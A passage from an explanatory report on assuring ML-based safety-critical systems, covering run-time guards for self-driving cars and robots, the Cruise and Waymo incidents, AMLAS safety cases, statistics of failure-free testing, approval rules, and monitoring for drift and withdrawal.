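A penalty in training makes large jumps rarer but does not prevent them. A run-time guard could compare every recommendation with the current dose and hold back a large change until a doctor confirms it. It should not ban such changes, because the doctors made them in 3 percent of patients and some were probably necessary.

This guard would also depend on accurate information. Suppose the record shows that a patient is receiving 0.27, but the pump has stopped. If the program recommends 0.786, the guard calculates a change of about 0.52 and allows it, but the patient's dose actually jumps from 0 to 0.786. Jia and colleagues list several causes of this kind of error, including a failed pump, a kinked line, corrupted data and values from the wrong patient.

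### The guard must also see

Conventional software can easily check the distance to another car, an airspace boundary or a change in dose. These cases support the claim of Jha and colleagues within its limits, but each check used a fact about the world that a person or another system had to supply. The aircraft gets its position from satellite navigation, which involves no machine learning, but a car has no such source for the positions of pedestrians.

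Engineers can sometimes remove the need for sophisticated perception by changing the system. For example, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running an autonomous shuttle on rails or a dedicated track instead of a shared road. On an ordinary road, the guard uses either its own simple sensing or the main system's world model.

| | Guard with its own simple sensing | Guard that shares the main world model |
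|---|---|---|
| Example | Radar that triggers emergency braking | RSS check on the planned path |
| Catches | An obstacle close ahead, even if the main system missed it | Unsafe plans of many kinds, several seconds early |
| Misses | Hazards outside its few functions | Anything that the model leaves out or gets wrong |
| Typical side effect | Abrupt braking, or steering that conflicts with a good plan | Few conflicts with the plan |

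Separate emergency braking is valuable because it can work when the main perception system fails, but it covers a limited range of dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a US study that sorted 5.9 million crashes by human drivers into 37 categories, only some of which are forward collisions. They also cite American Automobile Association tests in which emergency braking helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against side collisions at junctions. A self-driving car may also fail in different ways from a human driver.

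A simple guard can create danger because it has no information about the planned manoeuvre. Jha and colleagues point out that if a car moves over to leave a cyclist plenty of room, a separate lane-keeping guard might treat this as drifting and steer the car back towards the cyclist.

A guard that uses the same world model as the planner avoids such conflicts, but it is subject to the same perception errors. Suppose that of every 100 dangerous plans, 60 are bad decisions based on a correct model and 40 are reasonable decisions based on a model that is missing a pedestrian. A perfect guard that uses the same model catches the 60 and approves the 40. If an independent emergency brake then catches half of those 40, the total caught rises to 80.

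Jha and colleagues see two difficulties with giving the guard its own perception. A second learned system would need the same assurance as the first, and it would probably get less money and testing, making it less trustworthy. If conventional software could build an equally good model for the guard, the main system could use that software too. They therefore prefer a shared or similar model for most checks, with independent guards for last-second emergencies and for leaving the operational domain. They would put most of the effort into making the model accurate.

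Bloomfield and Rushby take a layered version from nuclear power. A reactor has a control system for normal operation, a limitation system that corrects it when the plant approaches its limits, and a shutdown system with the strongest assurance. The limitation system cannot guarantee safety, but it makes disruptive emergency shutdowns rarer. A car could similarly have a learned driving system, a second learned system that concentrates on safety, and a conventional emergency brake. The brake's crude interventions would be tolerable if they were rare enough. This is the most convincing of the designs, provided that the second system does not simply use the first one's world model. If it does, only the brake protects a pedestrian whom the model leaves out.

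Jha and colleagues' claim therefore holds for many physical limits, provided the condition they state is met. For a car in traffic, meeting that condition is most of the safety problem.

### Cruise: a fallback that did harm

The San Francisco collision of 2 October 2023, which Bloomfield and Rushby mention, shows how a perception error can make a fallback dangerous. Another car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. As a fallback, the Cruise car then began to pull over to the side of the road, dragging her along.

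In its recall report to NHTSA the next month, Cruise said that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a collision from the side. The software therefore tried to move the car out of traffic instead of keeping it where it was. Pulling over makes sense after a minor knock from the side, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash, but it was disastrous in the crash that had actually happened.

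A guard that checked the planned path for obstacles might not have helped, because the road ahead may have been clear and the person was under the car, where few sensors reach. A simple independent rule could have worked better, such as keeping the car still after any contact that might involve a person until a human had checked around and beneath it. This rule would block some traffic, but it would not require the software to work out what kind of collision had just happened.

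### Waymo and stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers generally must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop sign extended, because children may be crossing. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo driverless car in Atlanta stopped beside such a bus and then drove around it while children were getting off. Waymo issued a software recall that December.

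The car's stop shows that it responded to something in the scene, but not why it then moved. Perception may have lost track of the lights or the stop sign. Or the decision software may have recorded both correctly and applied a rule for going around a stopped vehicle. The two errors would look the same from the street, but fixing the first would require better detection, and fixing the second would require a different rule.

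These incidents also show the limits of a guard that only prevents collisions. A car can pass a stopped school bus slowly, keep a safe distance from every visible person and obey the rules on following distance, yet still endanger a child who may step out from in front of the bus. A guard could forbid passing any bus whose stop sign is out, but perception would still have to recognise the school bus and detect its signals. If perception classified it as an ordinary bus, the guard would allow the car to pass.

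### One network from sensors to actions

Instead of separating perception from decision, some developers train a single network to turn camera images directly into steering or movement, which engineers call an end-to-end design. Many robot developers now start from a foundation model, a very large network that others have already trained on broad data. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes models that take images and a written instruction and produce the robot's movements. One of them, OpenVLA, has seven billion parameters.

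A single network can use any detail that helps, whereas a list of objects contains only what its designers decided to include. The list may record "pedestrian, standing, 12 metres ahead" and leave out that she is looking over her shoulder for a gap in the traffic. Training on the final action also improves perception where errors affect the driving, while training a detector separately may give every miss equal weight. Links between separate components also cause errors, as in the Tempe crash. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) favours keeping the components separate but accepts that information can be lost at each boundary.

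Without a readable world model, a guard has no pedestrian position to put into a safety formula. Engineers cannot require that the network miss a person in at most one frame in five, because it does not output its detections. After a crash, investigators have no list of classifications like the one they used to explain the collision in Tempe. Engineers can still limit a robot's speed and force, keep it inside a fenced area, or add a guard with its own sensors.

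A guard needs an accurate picture of the surroundings, which can come from a separate perception system. It does not need to know how the network chose its action. Engineers could also train the network to output a list of objects along with each action. An accurate list would be useful to a guard, but it would not prove that the network had based the action on it, so investigators who relied on the list could explain a crash wrongly.

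Another approach aims to make the model itself safe by training it to follow principles and human preferences. Kim and colleagues accept that such training can greatly improve typical behaviour, but object that when the model meets a new hazard and fails, nothing checks its output before it reaches the motors. Catastrophic failures are also rare in training data, so the model has few examples of the cases that matter most.

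Their alternative is a set of separate safety modules that the robot cannot bypass. One layer monitors perception, planning and control for signs of risk. A second layer intervenes through a "decision gate", which can reject a plan and request another, and an "action gate", which can change or stop a movement that would break a physical limit.

The two gates are necessary because physical checks do not account for context. A robot arm can hold out a knife slowly, gently and without touching anyone, and still be doing something dangerous. This further limits the claim that conventional software can guard actions, because whether to hand a particular person a knife is harder to put into a formula than distance or force.

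Zheng and colleagues propose restoring an explicit world model that describes objects, positions and relationships. Foundation models would help build this description but would not control the machine directly. For a pedestrian, the description would include the label, the evidence for it, how long and where it remains valid, how uncertain it is, and the conditions in which the perception system should be reliable. If those conditions no longer held, the system would have to report "unknown" instead of passing on a guess. Conventional programs could then check plans against the description, and a verified controller would take over if a check failed.

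Both works argue for a design, but neither reports tests of a complete system. Zheng and colleagues concede that sensor noise, hidden objects and unfamiliar conditions will still cause errors in the world model, so a readable model can still be wrong. The decision gate that Kim and colleagues propose has a similar weakness. Judging whether an instruction is dangerous in context may require a language model, and they acknowledge that such a model can produce false information or be manipulated. A robot's developers would therefore have to measure how often the gate approves plans that are physically safe but dangerous in context, and how often it rejects harmless ones.

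## Judging whether the evidence is enough

An assessor has to decide whether a system may go into use, and most of the evidence comes from the company that wants approval. According to Paterson and colleagues, standards and regulations for nuclear power, air traffic control and medical devices call for developers to present that evidence as a safety case.

### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument that starts with a broad claim, such as "this shuttle is acceptably safe on this route". The developer splits the claim into narrower ones until test results or other evidence can support each one directly. The case also states its assumptions, so that if the route or camera changes, the developer can see which parts of the argument no longer hold.

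The assessor's main task is to look for reasons the argument might fail. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote template safety arguments for the UK's defence science laboratory, call these reasons defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports it.

Suppose a developer claims that a detector misses at most 2 percent of pedestrians in rain, and offers tests on 5,000 images as evidence. Reports of a much higher miss rate on the road would rebut the claim. If the test images came from the same drives as the training images, the overlap would undercut the evidence, because the detector may have learned those particular streets. The claim could still be true, but the developer would need new tests to support it. An assessor should expect the safety case to list such doubts and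 answer each one, and should be suspicious if it lists none.

### The six stages of AMLAS

SMIRK's developers followed AMLAS, a University of York process for building a safety case for an ML component while developing the component. Paterson and colleagues illustrate the process with a car that has to recognise stop signs.

| Stage | What the developer does | Stop sign example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Sets safety requirements for the component, without reference to ML | Detect the sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres; report a false one in under 1% of frames; place it within 1.2 metres |
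| 2. Requirements | Turns them into targets that a model can be tested against | Mean average precision of at least 0.90, in rain, fog and glare too |
| 3. Data | Specifies, collects and checks the data | Remove German signs that UK roads do not have; add synthetic images of heavy rain |
| 4. Learning | Trains candidate models and records the reasons for each choice | Pick the best trade-off between missed and false signs |
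| 5. Verification | Tests the model on data kept away from its developers | Add fog, hidden signs and poor light |
| 6. Deployment | Installs the model, tests it in place and monitors it | Retest after compressing the network for the car's computer |

Errors can enter between stages, so an assessor should check that each stage's output meets the demands of the previous stage. The stop sign example has such a gap because mean average precision combines missed and false detections in one score. A detector that finds 90 percent of stop signs and never reports a false one scores 0.90, which meets the stage 2 target, but it misses 10 percent of signs, twice as many as stage 1 allows. Paterson and colleagues ask developers to show that the ML target guarantees the original requirements, and this target would fail that check.

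The data requirement is also harder to meet than it looks. Paterson and colleagues list six features, including rain, fog and damage to the sign, with three or four levels each. That makes 1,728 combinations, and they want examples of every viable one. If half are viable and each needs 60 test images, the developer needs about 52,000 in total. Sixty is roughly the minimum needed to show a miss rate below 5 percent with 95 percent confidence, and it is enough only if the detector makes no mistakes on them.

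AMLAS covers only the ML component, so developers need to combine it with a process for the whole system, such as SACE. It mainly suits supervised learning for perception and prediction. Festor and colleagues applied it to the AI Clinician, which used reinforcement learning, but the first two stages were difficult because sepsis and its hospital setting are complex and highly uncertain. Clinicians, ML developers and safety engineers had to work closely together to define which treatments were unsafe. Paterson and colleagues concede that nobody has settled how to define precise safety metrics for ML or how to justify a choice of data.

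### Evidence to demand for a perception function

- **A traceable requirement.** The developer should show how each limit on errors follows from a hazard, and include a limit on objects missed for a whole encounter.
- **A comparison of the data with the operational domain.** This should give the number of different people, places and days in each condition, and the results of an audit of the labels.
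- **Results for each scenario and group.** Each error rate needs a confidence limit, and the tests need data that the developers have never seen.
- **Tests on the installed hardware.** Li, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI in Action*, warn that a model trained on simulated high-definition images will fail if the real camera has a much lower resolution.
- **Counts of joint failures.** If the safety case relies on two sensors, the developer should report how often both miss the same object.
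- **Tests of uncertainty and alarms.** These should cover calibration in each condition, departures from the operational domain, and false alarms per hour.
- **Tests of the complete system.** The developer should show that the car avoids the person, since an accurate detection can still arrive too late.

### Evidence to demand for decision support

- **The objective and who chose it.** The developer should explain what the model learned to predict, where the labels came from and how the training weighed a miss against a false alarm.
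- **A reason to believe that acting on the output helps.** A correct prediction under usual care does not show what will happen if the hospital changes that care.
- **A test at the site, with the threshold the site will use.** It should report alerts per shift, the share that are right and the cases missed, counted at the moments when staff would have to act.
- **A comparison of people with and without the tool.** Clinical trials provide the best evidence if they measure what happened to patients.
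- **The rate at which reviewers catch wrong advice.** The test needs the same kind of staff, the same workload and realistic errors.
- **The effect on cases without an alert.** The developer should show whether staff check these cases less often than before.
- **Limits on dangerous recommendations.** These include a check on the input data as well as on the dose or action.
- **A plan for working without the tool.** The site should test whether staff can still do the task when it is switched off.

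Accuracy on a test set is only a small part of the evidence needed for either function. Suppose two detectors each find 990 of 1,000 pedestrians, so their accuracy is the same. One misses ten people 90 metres away but finds them all a second later, so it is unlikely to kill anyone. The other is likely to kill someone, because the ten people it misses are directly in front of the car.

For decision support, even a test weighted by danger doesn't measure how users respond to the output. Suppose a sepsis alert catches 90 of 100 cases at each of two hospitals. If staff act in time on 80 percent of the correct alerts at the first hospital and 40 percent at the second, the same software leads to timely treatment for 72 patients at the first and 36 at the second. The National Academies committee finds that ML research still mostly evaluates components by their accuracy on a single task, and it sees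 gaps in both the science and the practice of testing whole systems.

Mathematical proof cannot yet fill these gaps for perception, since the committee puts current verification methods orders of magnitude behind the leading perception models.

### What failure-free testing can show

If a system fails at a constant rate of *λ* per hour, the chance that it runs for *n* hours without failing is e^(−*λn*). This chance falls to 5 percent when *λn* is about 3. After *n* hours without a failure, an assessor can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 3/*n*.

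The usual target for catastrophic failures in airliners is 10⁻⁹ per hour. To show this by testing alone, a developer would need 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years, or 340 years with 1,000 copies running day and night. Bloomfield and Rushby give about a billion hours because they use a weaker criterion, estimating that a system that has run *n* hours without a failure has an even chance of running another *n* without one.

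Bloomfield and Rushby consider a target for cars of one death per billion miles, about ten times better than US drivers achieve. At 25 mph, a billion miles takes 40 million hours, so the target is 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour. They give 4 × 10⁻⁷, which is 16 times too high. They may have confused the rate with the interval between deaths, which is 4 × 10⁷ hours.

The correction strengthens their argument. They expect the public to demand self-driving cars that are 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers, and say this would match or exceed the requirement for airliners. The corrected figure gives targets of 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ and 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, the first looser than the airliner target and the second stricter. With the printed figure, even the stricter target would be four times looser than the airliner target.

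Showing that cars meet the more modest target of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ would still take 120 million hours, or 3 billion miles, of driving without a death. A single death would raise the requirement to about 190 million hours, because the upper bound on the failure rate after one failure in *n* hours is 4.7/*n*.

These hours must also come from the conditions in which the car will operate, and from the same software. A thousand cars driving non-stop for a month accumulate 720,000 hours, which can show only that the rate is below 4.2 × 10⁻⁶, about 170 times the target. If the developer then installs an update that could affect safety, the count starts again.

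Staged tests can reduce the amount of testing needed for a known danger. Suppose a child runs into the road in front of a car once in 10,000 hours of driving, and the safety case allows one death in 100 million hours from this cause. The car can then fail in at most one in 10,000 of these encounters. A developer could show this with 30,000 successful encounters in a simulator or on a test track, instead of 300 million hours of ordinary driving. The result depends on how realistic the encounters are and how accurately the developer knows their frequency. The tests provide no evidence about dangers that nobody thought to stage.

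Testing alone can be enough for less demanding targets. If a dosing tool may recommend a dangerous dose for at most one patient in 1,000, testing it on 3,000 representative patients without a dangerous recommendation would support the claim that it meets that limit. The patients must all be different, since 3,000 recommendations for the same 50 people would be much weaker evidence.

### Prior confidence and staged deployment

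Regulators approve aircraft despite these numbers because they do not rely on testing alone. Engineers can trace conventional software to its requirements and explain why it meets them, so an assessor has grounds to believe it contains no dangerous faults. Bloomfield and Rushby describe Conservative Bayesian Inference, a method that combines this prior confidence with test results.

Suppose an assessor gives a probability *p* to the system having no dangerous fault, and the system then runs for *n* hours without failing. Let *x* be the chance that a faulty system would have survived those *n* hours. The chance that the real system survives another 10*n* hours is

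(*p* + (1 − *p*)*x*¹¹) / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*x*)

Nobody knows *x*, so the assessor assumes the value that gives the worst result. A fault that often causes failures would probably have appeared in the test, and one that almost never does is unlikely to appear soon, so the worst case is a fault that causes failures at some intermediate rate. If *p* is 95 percent, the chance of surviving another 10*n* hours is at least 96 percent. The chance would be 9 percent under the criterion that assumes no prior confidence and gives even odds of surviving another *n* hours.

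Deploying a system in stages further reduces the evidence needed at the start. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a new system does not need evidence for a billion hours on its first day, because only a few copies will be in use. If those copies run for a total of 100,000 hours in the first year, 10,000 hours of testing would be enough. That year's experience then supports ten times as much use in the next stage, and five such stages reach a billion hours.

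Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that ML components qualify for this method. Developers shape a network's behaviour by experiment, and nobody understands it well enough to explain why it should be free of dangerous faults. A more basic difficulty is that the National Academies committee expects ML perception components never to be perfect. An assessor who accepts this has to set *p* close to zero. With *p* at 50 percent, the guaranteed chance of surviving another 10*n* hours drops to 60 percent, and with *p* at 5 percent, it drops to 9 percent.

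For systems with less at stake, though, Bloomfield and Rushby think carefully chosen training data, redundancy and run-time checks might justify enough prior confidence to support modest claims.

Staged deployment still limits harm if the assessor has no prior confidence, but it must be much slower. Suppose each stage adds only a tenth of the failure-free hours accumulated so far. Even if the true failure rate were at the upper bound of 3/*n*, the expected number of failures in a stage would be 0.3. Growing from 10,000 to a billion hours at this pace would take about 120 stages instead of five. A developer who plans to multiply the fleet by ten each year should have to explain where the prior confidence comes from.

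### Relying on guards or on the component

Bloomfield and Rushby want the safety case to depend as little as possible on ML. They compare eight designs, and the only ones they regard as assured have a conventionally engineered backup guard that does not use the main system's world model. They call a design only weakly assured if two learned perception systems feed one world model and a conventional guard checks the actions.

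The best argument for this view is that engineers can understand a small guard completely, so they can justify the prior confidence that makes testing feasible. A developer can also retrain the ML component without losing the evidence about the guard. For an unmanned aircraft in a block of empty airspace, the safety case hardly needs to mention the network.

He, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, argue for evidence about the learned system itself. They want developers to prove that the system's average risk across all the scenarios it will meet is below a threshold. They think it is infeasible to prove that a complex system is safe in every scenario. They also object that methods based on simplified models of the surroundings are too cautious, because these methods treat every state outside a proven safe region as dangerous,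 although most of these states are harmless.

This view is most convincing where no simple guard exists. No conventional program can check whether a mammogram contains a tumour, or whether the shape beside a parked van is a child. If evidence about an ML component's own performance could never justify trusting it, nobody could use it for these tasks, even if it made fewer mistakes than the people who do them now.

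Even if the result is called a proof, ordinary sampling would still need about 3 billion failure-free hours to establish a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. He and colleagues recognise rare failures as one of the two main obstacles. Their guarantee also depends on the distribution of scenarios, so it no longer holds if the roads or the patients change.

An assessor can use both approaches for different claims. Where a simple sensor and a verified program can prevent a catastrophe, the safety case should rely on them for the most demanding target. The evidence about the ML component then has to show only that the guard seldom intervenes, which is much easier. For example, 30,000 hours of driving can show that it intervenes less than once in 10,000 hours. Tests of the guard should concentrate on the situations in which the component fails, because the guard may fail in them too. If there is no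 guard for a hazard, as with a pedestrian who is missing from every sensor's output, the direct evidence has to support the whole claim. The developer may then have to narrow the operational domain until the evidence is sufficient.

### What approval requires

The requirements differ greatly between industries, and several are still changing.

| Use | Document | Status | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
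| Road vehicles | ISO/PAS 8800 | Published December 2024; voluntary | A safety process for AI throughout the vehicle's life |
| Self-driving vehicles | UL 4600 | Third edition, March 2023; voluntary | A safety case for the whole vehicle and its operation |
| Aircraft in Europe | EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposed 10 November 2025 | Evidence that the AI is trustworthy |
| Aircraft | SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | Still a draft in mid-2025 | A development process for ML in aviation products |
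| Medical devices in the US | FDA guidance on planned changes | Final since December 2024; non-binding | An agreed plan for updating the model |
| Critical infrastructure in the EU | AI Act, Annex III | High-risk duties from 2 December 2027 | Risk management, data quality, records and human oversight |
| Medical devices and lifts in the EU | AI Act, Annex I | High-risk duties from 2 August 2028 | The same, alongside existing product law |

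ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before experts agree on a full standard. UL 4600 requires the developer to argue that the vehicle is safe and lists topics the argument must cover, but it does not set a pass mark for driving. Neither document amounts to government approval. In the United States, manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA usually acts after a defect appears.

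EASA's proposal of November 2025 would create a general framework for all aviation sectors, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. In September 2026 EASA was still presenting that proposal and the draft Issue 03 of its concept paper to other authorities. An applicant therefore cannot yet rely on final rules and has to agree with EASA on what evidence will count. An applicant should also check the current status of the SAE and EUROCAE standard before citing it.

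The FDA's guidance covers retraining a model after approval. Normally, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new submission. The manufacturer can instead include a predetermined change control plan in its original application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and their possible effects and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. For example, a plan might allow retraining on images from a new make of scanner, provided that sensitivity stays above a stated limit for each patient group. A change outside the plan needs the usual review.

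The high-risk duties in the EU's AI Act were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that lawmakers chose fixed dates that do not depend on when technical standards are ready. The duties will cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. A hospital could therefore buy a diagnostic tool in July 2028 that never has to meet them, although the tool would still need approval under medical device law. An assessor who wants the same evidence for such a tool has to ask for it in the contract.

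The new dates do not apply to every machine in the same way. Aircraft and cars have their own EU safety laws, and lawmakers are supposed to introduce the AI Act's requirements through those laws. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the Omnibus moved industrial machinery into the same group.

The definition of a safety component is also narrower. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026) reported that under the provisional deal lawmakers reached in May, AI that only assists users would not automatically face high-risk duties if its failure created no risk to health or safety. That condition matters for decision support because advice can contribute to a death even when a person makes the final decision. A developer who relies on this exemption should have to show what happens when the advice is wrong and the user follows it.

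### Monitoring for perception drift

Approval depends on past tests, but cameras age, hospitals change their equipment and new vehicles appear on the road. Paterson and colleagues distinguish online monitoring, which checks during operation whether the component meets its requirements, from offline monitoring, which checks whether those requirements are still the right ones. They mention a tool for diagnosing prostate cancer that classified tissue correctly but marked too little of it on the map shown to the doctor. The developers had not listed this hazard and reopened their hazard analysis after it appeared in use.

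| Signal | What it may reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness, sharpness and size of objects in the images | A dirty lens, a new scanner or a change of season | The change may not affect the output |
| Rate of novelty alarms | New kinds of object or surroundings | Stays low if the alarm misses them too |
| Disagreement between sensors | Missed or misplaced objects | Stays low if all the sensors fail together |
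| Objects that vanish or change class | Unstable detection | Cannot reveal an object that was never detected |
| Errors in a sample that people have labelled | A real change in accuracy | Arrives late, and a small sample misses rare errors |

Labelled samples provide the most direct evidence. Suppose a detector normally misses 2 percent of pedestrians, and each month people label 400 pedestrians chosen at random from the fleet's recordings. They should find about eight misses. If the manufacturer investigates whenever there are 15 or more, it will have a false alarm about once every five years. If the miss rate doubles to 4 percent, this rule has a 63 percent chance of detecting the change in the first month and 86 percent within two. The labellers must choose pedestrians from the raw recordings, because a sample of the detector's reports would contain none of the people it missed.

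### Monitoring how people use advice

The model can stay the same while its users change, so a hospital also needs to measure what staff do with the advice.

| Signal | Possible problem | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Staff reject less advice | They have stopped checking it | The advice has improved |
| Staff accept advice within seconds | They approve it without looking | The cases are easy |
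| Staff dismiss more alerts | Too many false alarms | Staff already know about the patient |
| Staff find fewer cases that had no alert | They no longer look for them | The software now misses fewer |
| Staff do worse when the tool is off | Loss of skill, or of the habit of searching | The patients or workload changed |

Each signal has at least two explanations, which the hospital needs to tell apart. If staff reject less advice, the hospital can plant errors in the advice to check whether they still notice mistakes. It can also review patients who deteriorated without an alert to check whether nurses have become less watchful.

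Successful advice can also make the software look worse. Suppose an alert identifies 100 patients who would otherwise develop severe sepsis, and early treatment prevents it in 40. A monitoring system that counts an alert as correct only if severe sepsis follows will record those 40 as false alarms. If developers then retrain the model on these records, it may learn to rate similar patients as low risk. Reviewers should therefore judge a sample of alerts by the patient's condition at the time and the treatment that followed.

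### When to restrict or withdraw the system

Monitoring protects people only if a bad result leads to action. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes linking monitors to individual claims in the safety case. If an assumption fails, or if confidence in a claim drops below a set level such as 0.95, software marks the claim as reopened. Engineers then work out which other claims the problem affects and what new evidence they need. Abeywickrama and colleagues have so far built only the part used before deployment, for a robot that inspects nuclear stores, so we don't yet know how well the rest would work.

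The developer and the operator should agree on the triggers before deployment, when neither has yet had to explain an accident. Reasonable triggers include:

- serious harm, or a near miss, from a hazard that the safety case treated as controlled
- an error rate whose lower confidence limit is above the permitted rate
- use outside the operational domain without a warning
- a change to the sensors, software or workflow that the tests did not cover
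- reviewers who no longer have time to check the advice, or who fail to notice planted errors
- missing records that make any of these impossible to measure

The response can be proportionate. If a detector fails only in fog, the manufacturer can forbid its use in fog while engineers investigate. If an update caused the problem, the operator can return to the previous version. The operator should stop using the function altogether if nobody can define the conditions in which it is safe.

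Waiting for a statistically precise rate of rare catastrophic failures would lead to more deaths. Suppose a fleet of self-driving cars has a target of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour and causes a death within its first million hours. A fleet that met the target would have only about a 2.5 percent chance of causing a death that early, which is reason enough to suspend the service until investigators know the cause. After 100 million hours, a fleet that met the target would have caused 2.5 deaths on average, so two deaths would not show that the rate was too high, although each could still reveal a fault that needs correcting.

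Withdrawing a system can create a hazard if people have come to depend on it. A hospital that has halved its radiology staff cannot simply return to having two radiologists read each scan when it switches the software off. The assessor should therefore ask who would do the work the next day and whether they have practised it recently.
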